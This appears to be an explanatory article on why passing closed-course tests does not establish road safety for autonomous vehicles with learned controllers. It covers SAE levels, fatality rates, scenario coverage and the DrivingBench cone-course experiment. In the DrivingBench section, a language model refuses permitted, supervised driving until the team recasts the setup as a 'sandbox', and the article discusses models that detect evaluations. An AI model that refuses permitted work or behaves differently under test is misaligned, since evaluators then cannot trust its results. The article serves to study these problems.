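# Safety assurance for autonomous driving with learned controllers: why passing a closed-course test does not establish road safety

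## Closed courses, learned controllers and what road safety means

Safety assurance for autonomous driving means showing, with evidence, that a self-driving vehicle will cause acceptably little harm on public roads. Developers assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Some of the evidence comes from computer simulation, supervised drives in traffic, and the crash records of vehicles already in service. A good deal comes from closed courses, which are test sites shut to public traffic. They range from a car park with a few rows of cones to an artificial town with traffic lights and a railway crossing.

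### What happens on a closed course

The basic method of closed-course testing is to stage a driving situation, run it, change something and run it again. Engineers call the description of such a situation a scenario. It specifies the road layout, the other road users, and conditions such as light and weather. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, the test team can choose the oncoming car's speed and distance and repeat the same approach many times, which it can't do with ordinary traffic on a public road.

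Some of these runs will end in a collision, so the other road users are often soft targets, which are foam or fabric copies of cars, cyclists or pedestrians. They are built to resemble the real thing on camera and radar and to come apart harmlessly when a car hits them. A soft target can ride on a robot platform, a flat motorised slab that follows a programmed path.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a commercial system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The researchers used low robot platforms that could survive being driven over. The only equipment they attached to the Tesla was a high-precision satellite positioning receiver. The test system used its readings to adjust the platform's motion until the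 car and platform were in the planned relation to each other, and then the test case began. The system transmitted nothing to the Tesla, so the car had to detect the platform with its own sensors. Outsiders can therefore test a car they did not build, but time and the limits of the platforms restricted the team to only five test cases per scenario, with at least one at each level of risk.

Companies that own their sites can do far more. In 2020 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its site as 113 acres of a former air force base in California, with suburban driveways, wide avenues and roundabouts. By then its staff had compiled more than 40,000 scenarios. They took some from national databases of common crash types and others from incidents that test drivers had met in traffic, and they made some up. In one scenario, a person steps out of a portable toilet into the street. In another,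 rubbish falls off the lorry in front. Waymo estimated that some of these events happen once in hundreds of millions of miles, so waiting for them on public roads would be impractical as well as dangerous.

That is the main reason for using a closed course before public roads, but there are others. Nuro (2025), another developer of self-driving vehicles, uses its Las Vegas track after simulation and before public testing to check each new behaviour with real sensors, in situations such as a pedestrian emerging from a hidden spot at night or failed traffic lights. Waymo also uses its track to test hardware in rain tunnels and thermal chambers, and to check the simulator by physically re-creating scenarios that the software has already completed in simulation. One successful run on the track can then become the template for hundreds of simulated variations.

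These are companies' descriptions of their own work, and they are partly advertising. Neither Waymo nor Nuro states in them how often its software failed a scenario or what counted as a pass. Testing on a closed course is still sensible, because a vehicle that hits a foam pedestrian should not be driven near a real one, and it is much better to discover that on a track.

### From sensor data to steering

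The system under test is the self-driving car's software, which repeats the same cycle many times a second. It takes in data from cameras, often along with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Designs differ in how they turn the data into commands.

The traditional design is modular. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a cyclist is riding near the kerb. Perception converts the images into a list of objects, including a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction estimates a few likely paths for the cyclist over the next several seconds. Planning selects a path for the car. A hand-written planner does this using rules and penalties specified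 by engineers, such as a minimum gap when passing or a penalty for harsh braking. Control translates the chosen path into a steering angle and pedal commands.

This arrangement is attractive because each module has a clear job, which gives engineers a fair chance of finding where a fault occurred. Guan and colleagues see a weakness in the connections between modules. A perception module can score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and the list of objects it passes to the planner omits much of the information in the original images.

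An end-to-end system is the response to that problem. Its developers train the whole process from sensor data to driving output together, to optimise the final driving behaviour. The output may be steering and throttle commands, or a path for a conventional control module to follow. Early systems were close to a single undifferentiated neural network, but Guan and colleagues point out that many current ones keep recognisable internal stages. UniAD, an influential research design, still detects objects, tracks them, builds a map and predicts motion, but training tunes all these stages towards the final plan.

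A learned controller, or driving policy, is driving software whose behaviour comes wholly or largely from training on data or from trial and error. End-to-end systems are a clear example. A modular system with a hand-written planner does not count as one, even though its perception module is now almost certainly a neural network.

If engineers write a rule that the car must leave a metre and a half when passing a cyclist, a reviewer can find the rule and question it, though the car may still hit a cyclist that its perception system misses. A learned controller may leave the same gap on every run without containing any such rule. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as they would a rule. Reviewers can examine the training data and probe the network's internal stages, but they learn most of what they know about its driving by watching it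 drive. Safety assessments of learned controllers therefore rely more on test results, so it matters more to be clear about what those results support.

Most learned controllers start from imitation learning. Developers record people driving and store the sensor input *o* and the driver's action *a* at each moment. They then train the network, a function π, to minimize the average gap between its output π(*o*) and the human action *a* across the recordings. ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands this way in the late 1980s, and Nvidia's PilotNet did it on real roads in 2016 with a much larger network. At a junction, the same camera image can go with a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers gave the network a navigation command as a further input. The demonstrator does not have to be human. In Learning by Cheating, researchers first trained a "teacher" that received the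 exact state of the simulated world, then trained a camera-based "student" to copy it. In every version, the controller learns from situations in the demonstrations, which leaves it exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

In reinforcement learning, the controller learns from a numerical reward instead of from demonstrations. It practises driving, usually in a simulator because crashes on a real street would be dangerous, and receives a reward after each step. The reward might be positive for progress along the route and heavily negative for a crash. Over many attempts, training shifts the controller towards actions that raise the expected total reward. This lets the controller practise recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings of competent drivers seldom show. However, the designers have to define good driving as a formula,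 and the controller practises only against the traffic in the simulator. Guan and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning has so far been less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving, and most useful as an addition to it.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a test result needs to establish depends on whether a human will be watching the road. The usual vocabulary for this comes from J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. The level names below come from the 2021 edition, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the division of work follows the plainer wording of the current revision, *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026).

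| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Supervises continually, steps in when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Supervises continually, steps in when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All the driving, under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
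| 4 | High driving automation | All the driving, under defined conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance. A human must watch the road the whole time, however smoothly the car steers, and safety depends on both the driver and the system. Systems from Level 3 up are automated driving and need no supervision while switched on, although at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over when the system signals a handover.

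An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole "dynamic driving task" at Levels 3 to 5. This task covers operating a vehicle in traffic from moment to moment, but not strategic choices such as where to go (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2018).

An automation level describes who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, and J3016 explicitly states that it "is not a safety standard". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also classifies by intention. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, a prototype counts as an ADS if its makers intend the mature version to be one, even with a safety operator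 on board. A company can therefore truthfully describe a vehicle as a Level 4 prototype before anyone has shown that it can operate without a human.

The "defined conditions" at Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, or ODD. They are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers designed the system to drive. One ODD might be the surface streets of a single city, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night but not in snow. The AVSC, an industry consortium, has published a list of variables for describing ODDs, so that developers can tell public agencies and the public what theirs are. Without that information, the claim that a Level 4 vehicle "drives itself" is nearly meaningless, because it doesn't apply to roads outside the vehicle's ODD.

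### Road safety as a rate

No vehicle can be guaranteed never to hurt anyone, so road safety here means the amount of harm per distance driven in a stated operational design domain (ODD). Harm can mean deaths, injuries or property damage, and the rate depends on which of these is counted.

The standard US measure of road deaths is the number per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts that year's deaths at 36,640, a rate of 1.10, down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 rate is about one death for every 91 million miles. The count includes pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles, provided they die within 30 days of the crash.

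NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died between January and June 2026, a rate of 1.02, according to its November 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. This rate is not directly comparable with the full-year rate of 1.10 because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. Compared with the first half of 2025, the rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02. Both totals are early estimates that NHTSA will revise.

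Fatality rates also vary widely around the national average, with NHTSA's estimated state rates for 2025 ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A vehicle that matched the national rate would be nearly twice as deadly as the surrounding traffic if it drove only in Massachusetts, where the rate is 0.57, but less deadly than the surrounding traffic if it drove only in Arizona, where the rate is 1.50. The definition should therefore include the ODD, because a rate of harm means little unless one knows which roads it refers to.

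### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

A driving examiner can assume that any human candidate already recognises a child, a dog or a fallen branch and has some idea of what each might do next. With a learned controller, those abilities also have to be demonstrated. People who watch a car stop for a dummy on a closed course may therefore be wrong to conclude that it is safe, even though licensing authorities seem to reason in much the same way when they let a new driver go out alone after a short test.

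The inference examined here is that a vehicle is safe on the road because it passed a closed-course test. It is tempting both for a robotaxi prototype on a purpose-built site and for a car that a language model drives around a cone course, as in DrivingBench. The premise is that a particular vehicle, running a particular version of its software, completed certain scenarios on a closed course, often with a trained safety driver who supervised and could take control. The conclusion is that the vehicle, unsupervised on public roads throughout a stated operational design domain (ODD), would cause harm at a rate per mile no higher than some acceptable threshold.

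## One passing run: a language model drives a cone course

In September 2026, a language model steered a real car around a cone course in an empty car park and stopped it in the marked finishing bay. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) published nearly everything about the run in *DrivingBench*, including the prompts, the camera images, the car's position and every command. This makes the run a good test case for whether passing a test shows that a system is safe.

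DrivingBench is a benchmark, a fixed task for comparing AI models. It tested four vision-language models, language models that accept images as well as text: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and Grok 4.6 from xAI. These models count as learned controllers, although they are general-purpose models used mostly for tasks like writing code, and the authors think it unlikely that any of them had training specific to driving.

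### The car, the tools and the course

Gault (2026) reports in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* that the team rented a 2022 Toyota Corolla without telling the rental company what they planned to do with it. They mounted a comma four on the windscreen. This aftermarket device has a forward-facing camera and a wide-angle camera, and can send steering, throttle and brake commands to the car. The device ran a modified version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. A laptop connected it to the language model over a phone's hotspot.

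Each model had three tools, which were commands it could issue from inside a chat. The *observe* tool returned the latest camera images and the car's speed and steering angle. The *set_motion* tool let the model choose a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The *stop_now* tool applied the brakes. A new motion command replaced the old one, and the car braked if a command ran out before the next arrived. The language model therefore did the perception, prediction and planning, while openpilot handled control.

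The car was deliberately designed to keep driving while the model worked out its next move. If a command had 20 seconds left and the model spent 10 of them planning, the car kept driving for those 10 seconds. In an earlier version, the models drew a path for the car to follow, and on one development run the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning. The software then rejected a good turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. In the final version, the tools reported the time and the age of each image, so the model at least had the information it needed to allow for the delay.

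Cones marked out a corridor in the shape of an upside-down U. It ran about 47 metres up one aisle, 27 metres across the car park and 18 metres down another aisle, with a left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. It ended in a bay of blue cones, 7 metres by 5. A Chinese news report, Xinzhiyuan's (新智元) *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, gives the corridor's width as 8 metres, more than twice that of a typical American traffic lane.

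The software rejected any speed request above 3.5 metres per second, or about 8 miles an hour. One of the authors sat in the driver's seat throughout with a foot over the brake. They lined the car up on the same mark before each attempt, pressed a button to set it moving after the model's first command, and braked if the car left the course or was about to hit something.

The main score, progress, was the furthest point the car reached along the course's centreline while staying within 4 metres of it, as a percentage of the 127 metres to the finishing bay. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, and the trial stopped at the first success. After a failure, the operator sent a standard message asking the model to reflect on what had gone wrong, then another granting a further attempt.

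### Eleven attempts

| Model | Attempt | Progress | Distance driven | Time (min:s) | Share of time moving | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 49% | 67.3 m | 1:18 | 85% | Operator braked: over the left cone line at a right turn |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 100% | 134.7 m | 5:22 | 65% | Model stopped the car in the bay |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 9% | 17.5 m | 0:41 | 45% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
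| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 10% | 27.3 m | 3:10 | 15% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 45% | 73.7 m | 4:20 | 27% | Operator braked: too little room for a right turn |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 | 8% | 14.4 m | 0:35 | 35% | Operator braked: straight into a gate of cones |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 11% | 22.6 m | 0:49 | 39% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
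| Grok 4.6 | 3 | 10% | 22.2 m | 0:43 | 53% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 6% | 15.0 m | 0:28 | 42% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 6% | 15.6 m | 0:38 | 46% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 6% | 17.1 m | 0:27 | 36% | Operator braked: over the cone line at the first turn |

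Astra's successful run averaged about 0.4 metres per second, roughly a third of walking pace. The car entered the bay after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, and the official time of 5 minutes and 22 seconds includes stopping and handing back control. The authors think a person would need far less than a minute.

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, within about 15 metres of the start. The opening cones formed a diagonal line, and the models kept misjudging which side of it the lane was on. Sol relied on colour, taking a green cone for the left edge and a red one for the right, and steered between them. Both cones belonged to the same line, and the prompt had described the cones only as multicoloured. Grok's first attempt ended at a gate of cones. In its written review, Grok attributed this to the car being wider than it looked on camera, which the prompt had warned about.

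In the two failed attempts that got furthest, the model interpreted the scene more or less correctly but committed to a command too early. Astra judged the car to be straight and commanded 1.5 metres per second, and the car had no room left when the corridor bent right. Fable reached the same bend on its third attempt and commanded only 30% steering, 20 seconds after receiving its most recent image.

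Delay made all of this worse. The median gap between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for Astra, 5.4 for Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Fable. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and the car accepting Astra's command based on it. On Grok's second attempt, the final command came 17 seconds and 7.4 metres late. A model could avoid this by letting the car stop while the model worked, but the Corolla's steering motor turned the wheel only when the car was rolling, so a steering change took about 4 seconds from rest and 1.9 on the move.

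The equipment was partly to blame. At the steering angles the car usually reached, its turning radius was about 16 metres, which left little room to correct a mistake. The car could also lurch when starting. On Sol's third attempt, the model requested 1 metre per second and the car reached 2.8. The prompt was also misleading: it gave about 60 seconds as the time for a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 metre per second, when the true figure was closer to 25.

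Astra learned from its failure. In its review it proposed driving at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends, and on the second attempt every command stayed within that range. It also called *observe* 33 times instead of 13. Fable eventually identified which side of the diagonal line to drive on. Grok and Sol wrote largely accurate accounts of their mistakes and then repeated them. Grok, for example, wrote that it should send each command before the previous one expired, but on its next attempt the car stopped before each new command arrived.

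### When the model refused to drive

Before any of these attempts, the team had to get Astra to drive at all. During development, it often replied that it was ready but then, when the operator typed "GO", wrote that it could not issue motion commands to a physical car. Sol drove consistently with the same prompts and tools.

The team tried to find what triggered the refusals. Astra sometimes drove even when the prompt began by telling it that the car was real. It refused consistently when the prompt told it to treat the tool outputs as the source of truth and *observe* then reported that the tools were connected to a vehicle. When the team reassured Astra that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake, that the car had already completed more than ten supervised runs, and that people would approve every path, it refused earlier, before calling any tools. It also drove in none of the 16 conversations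 in which the team ordered it to stop deliberating and only call tools. Some models started the task when told it was a simulation, but stopped once they concluded from the camera images that the car was real.

Every model drove on every attempt once the team said less about the stakes. In the final version, the text that *observe* returned alongside the images gave only basic readings such as speed and steering, and the prompt described what to do without dwelling on what was physically happening. The team also named the connection to the car "drivingbench_sandbox", a sandbox being a programmer's term for an isolated test environment. Xinzhiyuan (新智元) credits the new name, reporting that Astra agreed to drive about 25% of the time before the change and every time after it. Ramabadran and colleagues conclude that no single word caused or stopped the refusals. That seems the safer reading,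 since they changed several things and ran no controlled comparison.

A test result is evidence about road safety only if the controller behaves on the road as it did in the test. Whether Astra drove depended on how strongly its inputs emphasised that the situation was real, and the team got its passing run by toning down that emphasis. On a public road, the camera images alone might be enough to bring the refusals back. A refusal in a car park harms nobody, but a controller that refuses to drive in moving traffic is dangerous.

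It would be worse if a controller drove more carefully whenever its inputs suggested a test. DrivingBench provides no evidence of this, because it measured whether the framing changed Astra's willingness to drive, not whether it changed the quality of the driving. It connects the refusals with earlier research in which language models could often tell that they were being evaluated. In a separate experiment that DrivingBench cites, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm, so it was not cautious about machines in general. A controller trained only on recordings of driving is probably much less able to recognise a test, so this problem mainly concerns general-purpose models.

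### Five conditions for inferring road safety

The authors claim that DrivingBench is, to their knowledge, the first benchmark in which general-purpose models must drive a real car, and that one such model can now complete a simple course at low speed under supervision. They do not claim that their car was safe, and they describe the models as still far from human level. Ramabadran told Gault that the aim was not to show that plugging ChatGPT into a car is practical.

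Suppose that someone nevertheless wanted to argue from this run to safety on public roads. The rate of harm is a sum over all the situations that a car meets in its ODD:

harm per mile = Σ *f*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

Here *f*(*s*) is the number of times per mile that situation *s* comes up, *p*(*s*) is the probability that the controller, driving alone, handles it badly enough to cause harm, and *h*(*s*) is the average harm when it does. Red lights have a high *f*, while a child running out between parked cars has a low *f* and a very high *h*. A closed-course test provides some information about *p* for the few situations on the course. A pass would show that the whole sum is below an acceptable threshold only if five conditions held.

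1. The course must contain the situations that matter, which are the ones that contribute most to the sum. The DrivingBench course had no other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights, as TMTPost (钛媒体), in *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), pointed out. It therefore left out almost everyone a car might hurt.

2. Behaviour must carry over to untested conditions, because no course can include every situation, or every variation of one. Astra passed at a crawl, on a course it had already half completed. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 65 metres in the 4.9 seconds that Astra typically took to issue a command.

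3. There must be enough trials to show that failures are rare. Astra passed once in two attempts and the trial then ended, so nobody knows whether it could have done it again. The authors count only one independent trial per model, since the attempts shared a chat, and that is far too few for a useful confidence interval.

4. The result must not depend on a human supervisor. The successful run does fairly well here, because the operator never had to brake before the car reached the bay. But the operator ended all ten of the other attempts by braking, several of them with the car pointing at a kerb or a planted island, so the absence of collisions is partly the operator's achievement. How much supervision lowers crash rates in traffic is a separate question.

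5. The pass mark must measure the risk of harm. Progress along a centreline does not. On Astra's first attempt the car swung as much as 5.4 metres from the centreline before recovering, and the run scored 49%. Had the authors required the car to stay within 3 metres instead of 4, the same driving would have scored 17%. On their website, Ramabadran and colleagues also explain that a run that ends in a collision keeps the progress it made up to that point, so a car that hit a wall near the finish would outrank one that stopped safely halfway.

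If all five conditions held, the argument would work. The trials would give good estimates of *p* without a supervisor, the choice of situations and the carry-over would extend those estimates to the rest of the ODD, and the pass mark would ensure that the resulting figure measured harm. The DrivingBench run clearly fails four of the conditions and partly meets the one about supervision. This is no criticism of the benchmark, which is meant for comparing models. A robotaxi company with its own proving ground would do much better on several of the conditions, but it would also need to meet all five.

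### The comparison with a human driving test

Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported in a headline that GPT-6 had passed "Subject Two", the closed-course part of the Chinese driving test, in a real car. TMTPost (钛媒体) correctly objected that DrivingBench did not follow any country's licensing standard. But that leaves open why a learned controller that did pass a real driving test shouldn't get a licence, as a person would.

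The objection has some force, because asking far more of software than of new human drivers could look like a double standard. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on the ethics of testing in traffic, compares test vehicles with teenagers, who drive first with an adult and then, after a very simple test, alone. Authorities have more recently restricted what teenage drivers may do before adulthood, but they still accept considerable risk from people who have shown little evidence that they can drive safely.

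An article in Scientific American argues that self-driving cars should have to pass tests of their driving as well as of their brakes and steering, just as regulators can establish that a drug is safe and effective from its results, without knowing how it works. The analogy is appealing for learned controllers because nobody can fully read their inner workings. But a drug trial measures health outcomes in a large number of patients. The equivalent for a car would be to count injuries over a very large number of miles, which a half-hour road test does not do.

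In May 2012, officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a Google self-driving car a driving test on open roads, and it passed. Harris reports in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that the test documents show Google had some control over the conditions. Google set the route and the acceptable weather, and one of its engineers had to take over twice, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Autonomous Car Passed The Nevada Driving Test With Some Help*. The car did cope with pedestrians and a cyclist who swerved in front of it, but a human candidate would not normally pass if someone else had to take the controls. Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had proposed a driver's test for autonomous vehicles. He expected the vehicles to be widely deployed within five to ten years.

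The best-known reply comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety. His *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) goes through the human driving test part by part. The written test covers the rules of the road, but a driver also has to know when to break them, such as when crossing a double yellow line to pass a broken-down lorry. The eye test checks that a person can see but not that they understand what they see. The road test covers parallel parking and signalling, but rarely a burst tyre, failed brakes or another driver running a red light.

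Koopman also treats the birth certificate as part of the driving test, because being 16 stands in for a certain maturity: noticing that a situation is unclear, slowing down because of it, and improvising a reasonable response. A 12-year-old who drove very well would still not get a licence. Nobody knows how to check that software has the judgement of a 16-year-old, and Koopman considers machine learning notoriously bad at recognising when it faces a situation it can't handle.

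Koopman concludes that passing a functional test, such as a driving test, does not prove that a car is safe, although failing one clearly shows a problem. A pass shows basic skills in the situations that happened to come up, and there are too many other situations for any set of tests to cover. Koopman would therefore also require evidence of rigorous engineering, with testing as a check that the engineering worked. Engineers likewise do not rely on test flights alone to establish that an aeroplane is safe.

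The point about maturity is probably weaker now than it was in 2020. A general-purpose model has learned a great deal about children, dogs and fallen branches that a driving system of that time had not, and Astra did slow down after its first failure. But the DrivingBench results show that such knowledge is not enough, because Grok and Sol explained their mistakes and then repeated them. If a human candidate explains that the car keeps rolling while they think, an examiner can reasonably expect them to act on it, but these results suggest that the examiner can't safely expect the same of a language model.

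Koopman's reply also leaves out a more mundane reason why a short test works tolerably well for people. Licensing authorities have been passing human drivers for generations, and crash statistics show how those drivers fared afterward. The US road death rate mostly reflects drivers who took a test like this. The rate isn't especially good, but authorities can use it to estimate roughly how much harm to expect from the next person who passes. No such record exists for language models that complete cone courses.

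## Which road situations a test course contains

DrivingBench failed the first condition, that the course must contain the situations that cause most of the harm on the road. A proving ground with junctions, traffic lights and soft targets can stage far more of these situations, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

### From a sentence to a test run

Manufacturers have traditionally tested driver assistance by driving many kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argued that this becomes too expensive at higher levels of automation, and that developers should choose situations deliberately and vary them. They proposed describing each situation at three levels of detail. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still starts from their terms.

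A functional scenario describes a road situation in words, such as "a pedestrian walks into a car's path from behind a parked van". Experts can discuss this description and notice what it omits, but it isn't specific enough to run as a test. A logical scenario turns the words into variables with ranges, so the car might travel at 15 to 40 miles an hour and the pedestrian might appear 10 to 45 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every variable, such as 30 miles an hour and 20 metres, so a test team can run it and repeat it. Adding a pass criterion, such as stopping without contact, makes it a test case, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

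The trouble starts when the team moves from ranges to single values. Suppose it tries only a few for each variable:

| Variable | Values | Number | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 15 to 40 mph in steps of 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 10 to 45 m in steps of 5 | 8 | 48 |
| Pedestrian's pace | Stroll, walk, jog, run | 4 | 192 |
| Pedestrian | Small child, adult, adult with pushchair | 3 | 576 |
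| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 | 1,728 |
| Road surface | Dry, wet | 2 | 3,456 |

One sentence has produced 3,456 concrete scenarios. Running each one three times, with ten minutes per run to reset the dummy and bring the car back, would take 216 eight-hour days. Testing every scenario with five colours of clothing would raise that to 1,080 days. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) states the general rule that the size of the scenario space is the product of the widths of all the continuous ranges and the numbers of discrete values, so each new variable multiplies the work.

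Test teams therefore run only some of the combinations in the grid. They might choose cases so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which here takes at least 48 cases instead of 3,456. This works well if failures depend on only one or two variables, but it can miss a failure that requires a combination of three, such as a small child running at dusk. Menzel and colleagues noted that such sampling methods are systematic but do not establish how much coverage is enough.

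### What a coverage figure counts

A claim of "90% coverage" is ambiguous. It can refer to parameter coverage, the share of the grid's cells that the team has tested, or to exposure-weighted coverage, the share of real encounters that fall into tested cells, which gives common situations more weight. If the team tests all the dry-road cases in the table and none of the wet ones, its parameter coverage is 50%, but its exposure-weighted coverage is 90% in a city where one such encounter in ten happens on a wet road.

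Neither figure reflects how likely the controller is to mishandle a situation or how bad the result would be, and a safety argument needs to account for both. If the car brakes poorly in the wet, the untested 10% of encounters could easily cause most of the injuries. Developers have to fall back on frequency because they can't know how likely the controller is to mishandle a situation until they have tested it.

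A situation that nobody has listed is missing from both figures, because it has no cell in the grid and does not show up in the frequencies unless somebody has recorded and labelled it. For example, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, analysed recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. They sorted the driving into ten categories, such as following a cruising vehicle, and found that about a quarter of the driving time belonged to none of them.

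At those moments the vehicle simply had no other traffic around it, or none doing anything on the list. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would have raised coverage to 100% without adding any driving data. The recordings also came from drones over only six sites, so even full coverage would provide no information about hazards that never appeared there. De Gelder and colleagues therefore treat the completeness of the data as a separate problem and leave it to future research.

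*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem (how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set) to estimate how complete a set of scenario categories is. If a category makes up a fraction *p* of all situations, the chance that *n* independent recordings contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a category that makes up one situation in 10,000, about 30,000 recordings reduce that chance to 5%. It takes more recordings to be confident of having seen every category of that frequency. Categories much rarer than the chosen frequency can still be missing, including many of the situations in which people die.

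The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, kept adding test scenarios from road data and scenario-generating software. They had no reliable way to tell when they had enough scenarios or whether the generated ones were realistic.

### The Ohio proving-ground tests

Track tests are much better at finding out what a particular vehicle can't do than at showing that it is safe. Engineers at the Transportation Research Center, a proving ground in Ohio, tested two Ford Transit vans before a state project put them on rural roads. The vans were Level 3 prototypes running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo is modular, so these were not tests of a fully learned controller, but the engineers faced the same problem of what to put on the course. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle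 Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2025) gives the main goal as identifying a safe operational design domain (ODD) for the vans, which is a more modest and achievable aim than showing that the vans were safe.

The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) gives the project's results. The engineers began with an empty track and stationary obstacles, and added moving traffic later. They did not test every combination of variables. For the obstacle tests, they placed a soft car, a trailer, or a dummy adult, child, cyclist or motorcyclist in the van's lane or the adjacent lane.

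The vans detected cars and adults at about 50 metres, but children and trailers at only about 24. With a braking rate *a* and a detection distance *d*, the highest speed from which a van can stop in time is √(2*ad*). The engineers assumed moderate braking of 0.3 g, which gives 38 mph for an adult and 27 mph for a child. The real limits are lower, because the formula assumes that the van brakes as soon as it detects the obstacle. One of the planned routes had a stretch with a 60 mph limit, well above both speeds.

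Other faults had little to do with obstacles. The driver could switch on automated driving while the lidar was off, which left the van effectively unable to detect its surroundings. If the driver switched it on at speed shortly before a lane change, the van swerved with about ten times the sideways acceleration of its normal lane changes. The van also drifted towards a soft car in its blind spot. The engineers turned findings like these into instructions for the safety drivers. One was to take over if the van was doing more than 25 miles an hour and did not start slowing for a small object. This is closed-course testing at its best, because it revealed faults like these, and the one involving the child dummy, away from public roads.

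The course also left out many road situations. The engineers tested in daylight and fair weather, on clearly marked lanes, with targets in plain view and generally nothing blocking the road ahead. These conditions excluded cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. At the traffic lights, the software had trouble detecting the right light for its lane, so the team set the lights for all the lanes to the same colour. The test van then stopped for red every time. Although this is good evidence that it can stop at a red light, it is poor evidence that it can read traffic lights correctly.

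The engineers acknowledged that track tests cover only a small portion of what a vehicle may meet, so they tried to find the cause of each failure and work out where else it would apply. This is probably the best available way to deal with the multiplying combinations of conditions, since a single cause, such as a detection distance of 24 metres, can explain the results in many of them. But it depends on finding the cause, and the team could not explain several of the occasions when Apollo switched itself off. Causes are even harder to find in a learned controller.

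On the rural routes, safety drivers often had to take over because of poor object detection, which the team had expected from the track tests. They also took over when the vans lost accurate positioning, most often on the route with the most hills and ravines. The track tests had shown that the vans relied on a single satellite positioning system, but not how often the terrain would make it inaccurate. One route had two roundabouts, but the team had never tested the vans on roundabouts and treated them as out of scope. The track tests provided almost no information about *f* in the harm formula, which is how often each situation comes up.

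### The Mcity assessment

The driver's test that Henry Liu proposed at the University of Michigan gives more weight to how often situations occur. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* divides the test into a Driver Licensing Test, made up of staged scenarios, and a Driving Intelligence Test, in which the car drives whole laps in simulated traffic.

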